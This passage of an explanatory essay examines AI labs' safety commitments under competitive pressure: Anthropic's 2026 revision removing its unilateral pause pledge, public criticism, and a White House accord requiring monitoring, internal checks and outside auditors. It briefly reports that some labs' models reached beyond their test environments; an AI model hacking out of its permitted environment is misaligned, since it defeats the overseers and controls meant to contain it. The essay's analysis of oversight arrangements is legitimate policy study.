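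Defensive technology also protects whoever is in power. In Levine and Modica's model, strong defences helped rival extractive states survive, so a world where defence is easier could be safer for dictatorships as well as for cautious democracies.

Buterin himself doubts that defence will be enough if superintelligence arrives soon. In a January 2025 follow-up essay, he suggested making AI users, developers and others legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. That would require a worldwide agreement, which defensive acceleration was supposed to make less necessary.

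### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has tried to be a cautious competitor in a fast industry. In September 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as its models gained more dangerous abilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment, regardless of what competitors did, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of ability.

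The third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy describes a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

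In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had reached a dangerous level. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which was too little to prove that they were dangerous and too much to call them safe.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, and the US government had done little about AI safety.
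- The higher levels might require safeguards that no company could achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had described its strictest standard for protecting AI models from theft as "currently not possible".

The announcement also contains evidence that caution had been manageable. Anthropic introduced its third level of safeguards in May 2025, mainly to stop people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons, and says the burden was reasonable. It stayed among the leading companies with these safeguards in place. Within months of Anthropic's original policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones, copying some of its practices.

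The new policy still allows a pause in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

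The first of these promises closely resembles the leader's choice in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a leader can slow down only by as much as its lead. Since leads in AI have recently lasted months, any pause would probably be short. Anthropic would also have to judge its competitors' secret projects, and it acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to do so. In place of the old promise, the company promised to publish safety goals, which it calls non-binding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some cases.

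Semafor reports that one Anthropic executive told *TIME* it made little sense to make unilateral commitments if "competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought the company had broken its word, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Such doubts matter in trust dilemmas, because a company is more likely to hold back if it believes its rivals' promises.

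On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, critics led by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control but "races to build it first", and that the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

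The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and leaders of groups that want to pause AI development. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster technological progress under the name Beff Jezos, and a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI. People with such different aims can agree that a company's actions don't match its reputation without agreeing on what it should have done. Anthropic did weaken its pledge in February, but "quietly" is a poor description because the company announced and explained the change in public. The statement doesn't address whether a pause by one company would have made the world safer.

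### The White House accord

By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking the whole industry to slow down to give safety measures time to catch up (ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety*, 2026). He proposed independent evaluations, common standards and international coordination, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported his concerns, according to the Free Press Journal (2026). If the heads of these three competing companies meant what they said, they were closer to a trust dilemma than to an arms race.

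Less than three weeks later, on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Companies should:

1. monitor what their most advanced models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems;
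2. have an internal team check that these controls work;
3. hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them too;
4. have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The wording about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that some of their models had reached beyond their test environments.

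The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, although the text does not rule out future laws. None of the four layers limits how quickly a company can develop AI or requires it to stop if an auditor finds a serious problem. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

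The accord reduces one disadvantage of caution, because when all six companies pay for auditors, none falls behind the others by doing so. But the accord doesn't cover Chinese developers, and a company that suspected another of hiring a lenient auditor would have no obvious remedy.

### Was the pressure real?

One reading of these events is that caution can't last if only one competitor practises it. Anthropic had built its reputation on safety but gave up its most demanding promise before that promise had required it to pause. The companies then accepted shared duties that didn't limit their speed. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts much the same, since a leader with close rivals can take only limited safety precautions without risking its lead.

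On the other reading, Anthropic gave in to pressure that it had mostly imagined. Anthropic says in its policy that the situation it feared had not happened, and its existing safeguards had been affordable. Moonshot likewise stayed ahead of other open-weight developers after removing some of its model's hacking ability. Nine months after the change, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion from its first public sale of shares, so it was hardly short of money. But investors might have paid much less if they had expected Anthropic to stop work while its rivals continued.

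The evidence for the second reading comes from precautions that burden a company far less than a pause would. Filters that block dangerous questions take some money and computing power, whereas a company that stops developing new models may lose customers and staff within months. Anthropic withdrew its promise before having to keep it, so nobody knows how much a leading company would lose by pausing, or whether its rivals would slow down too.
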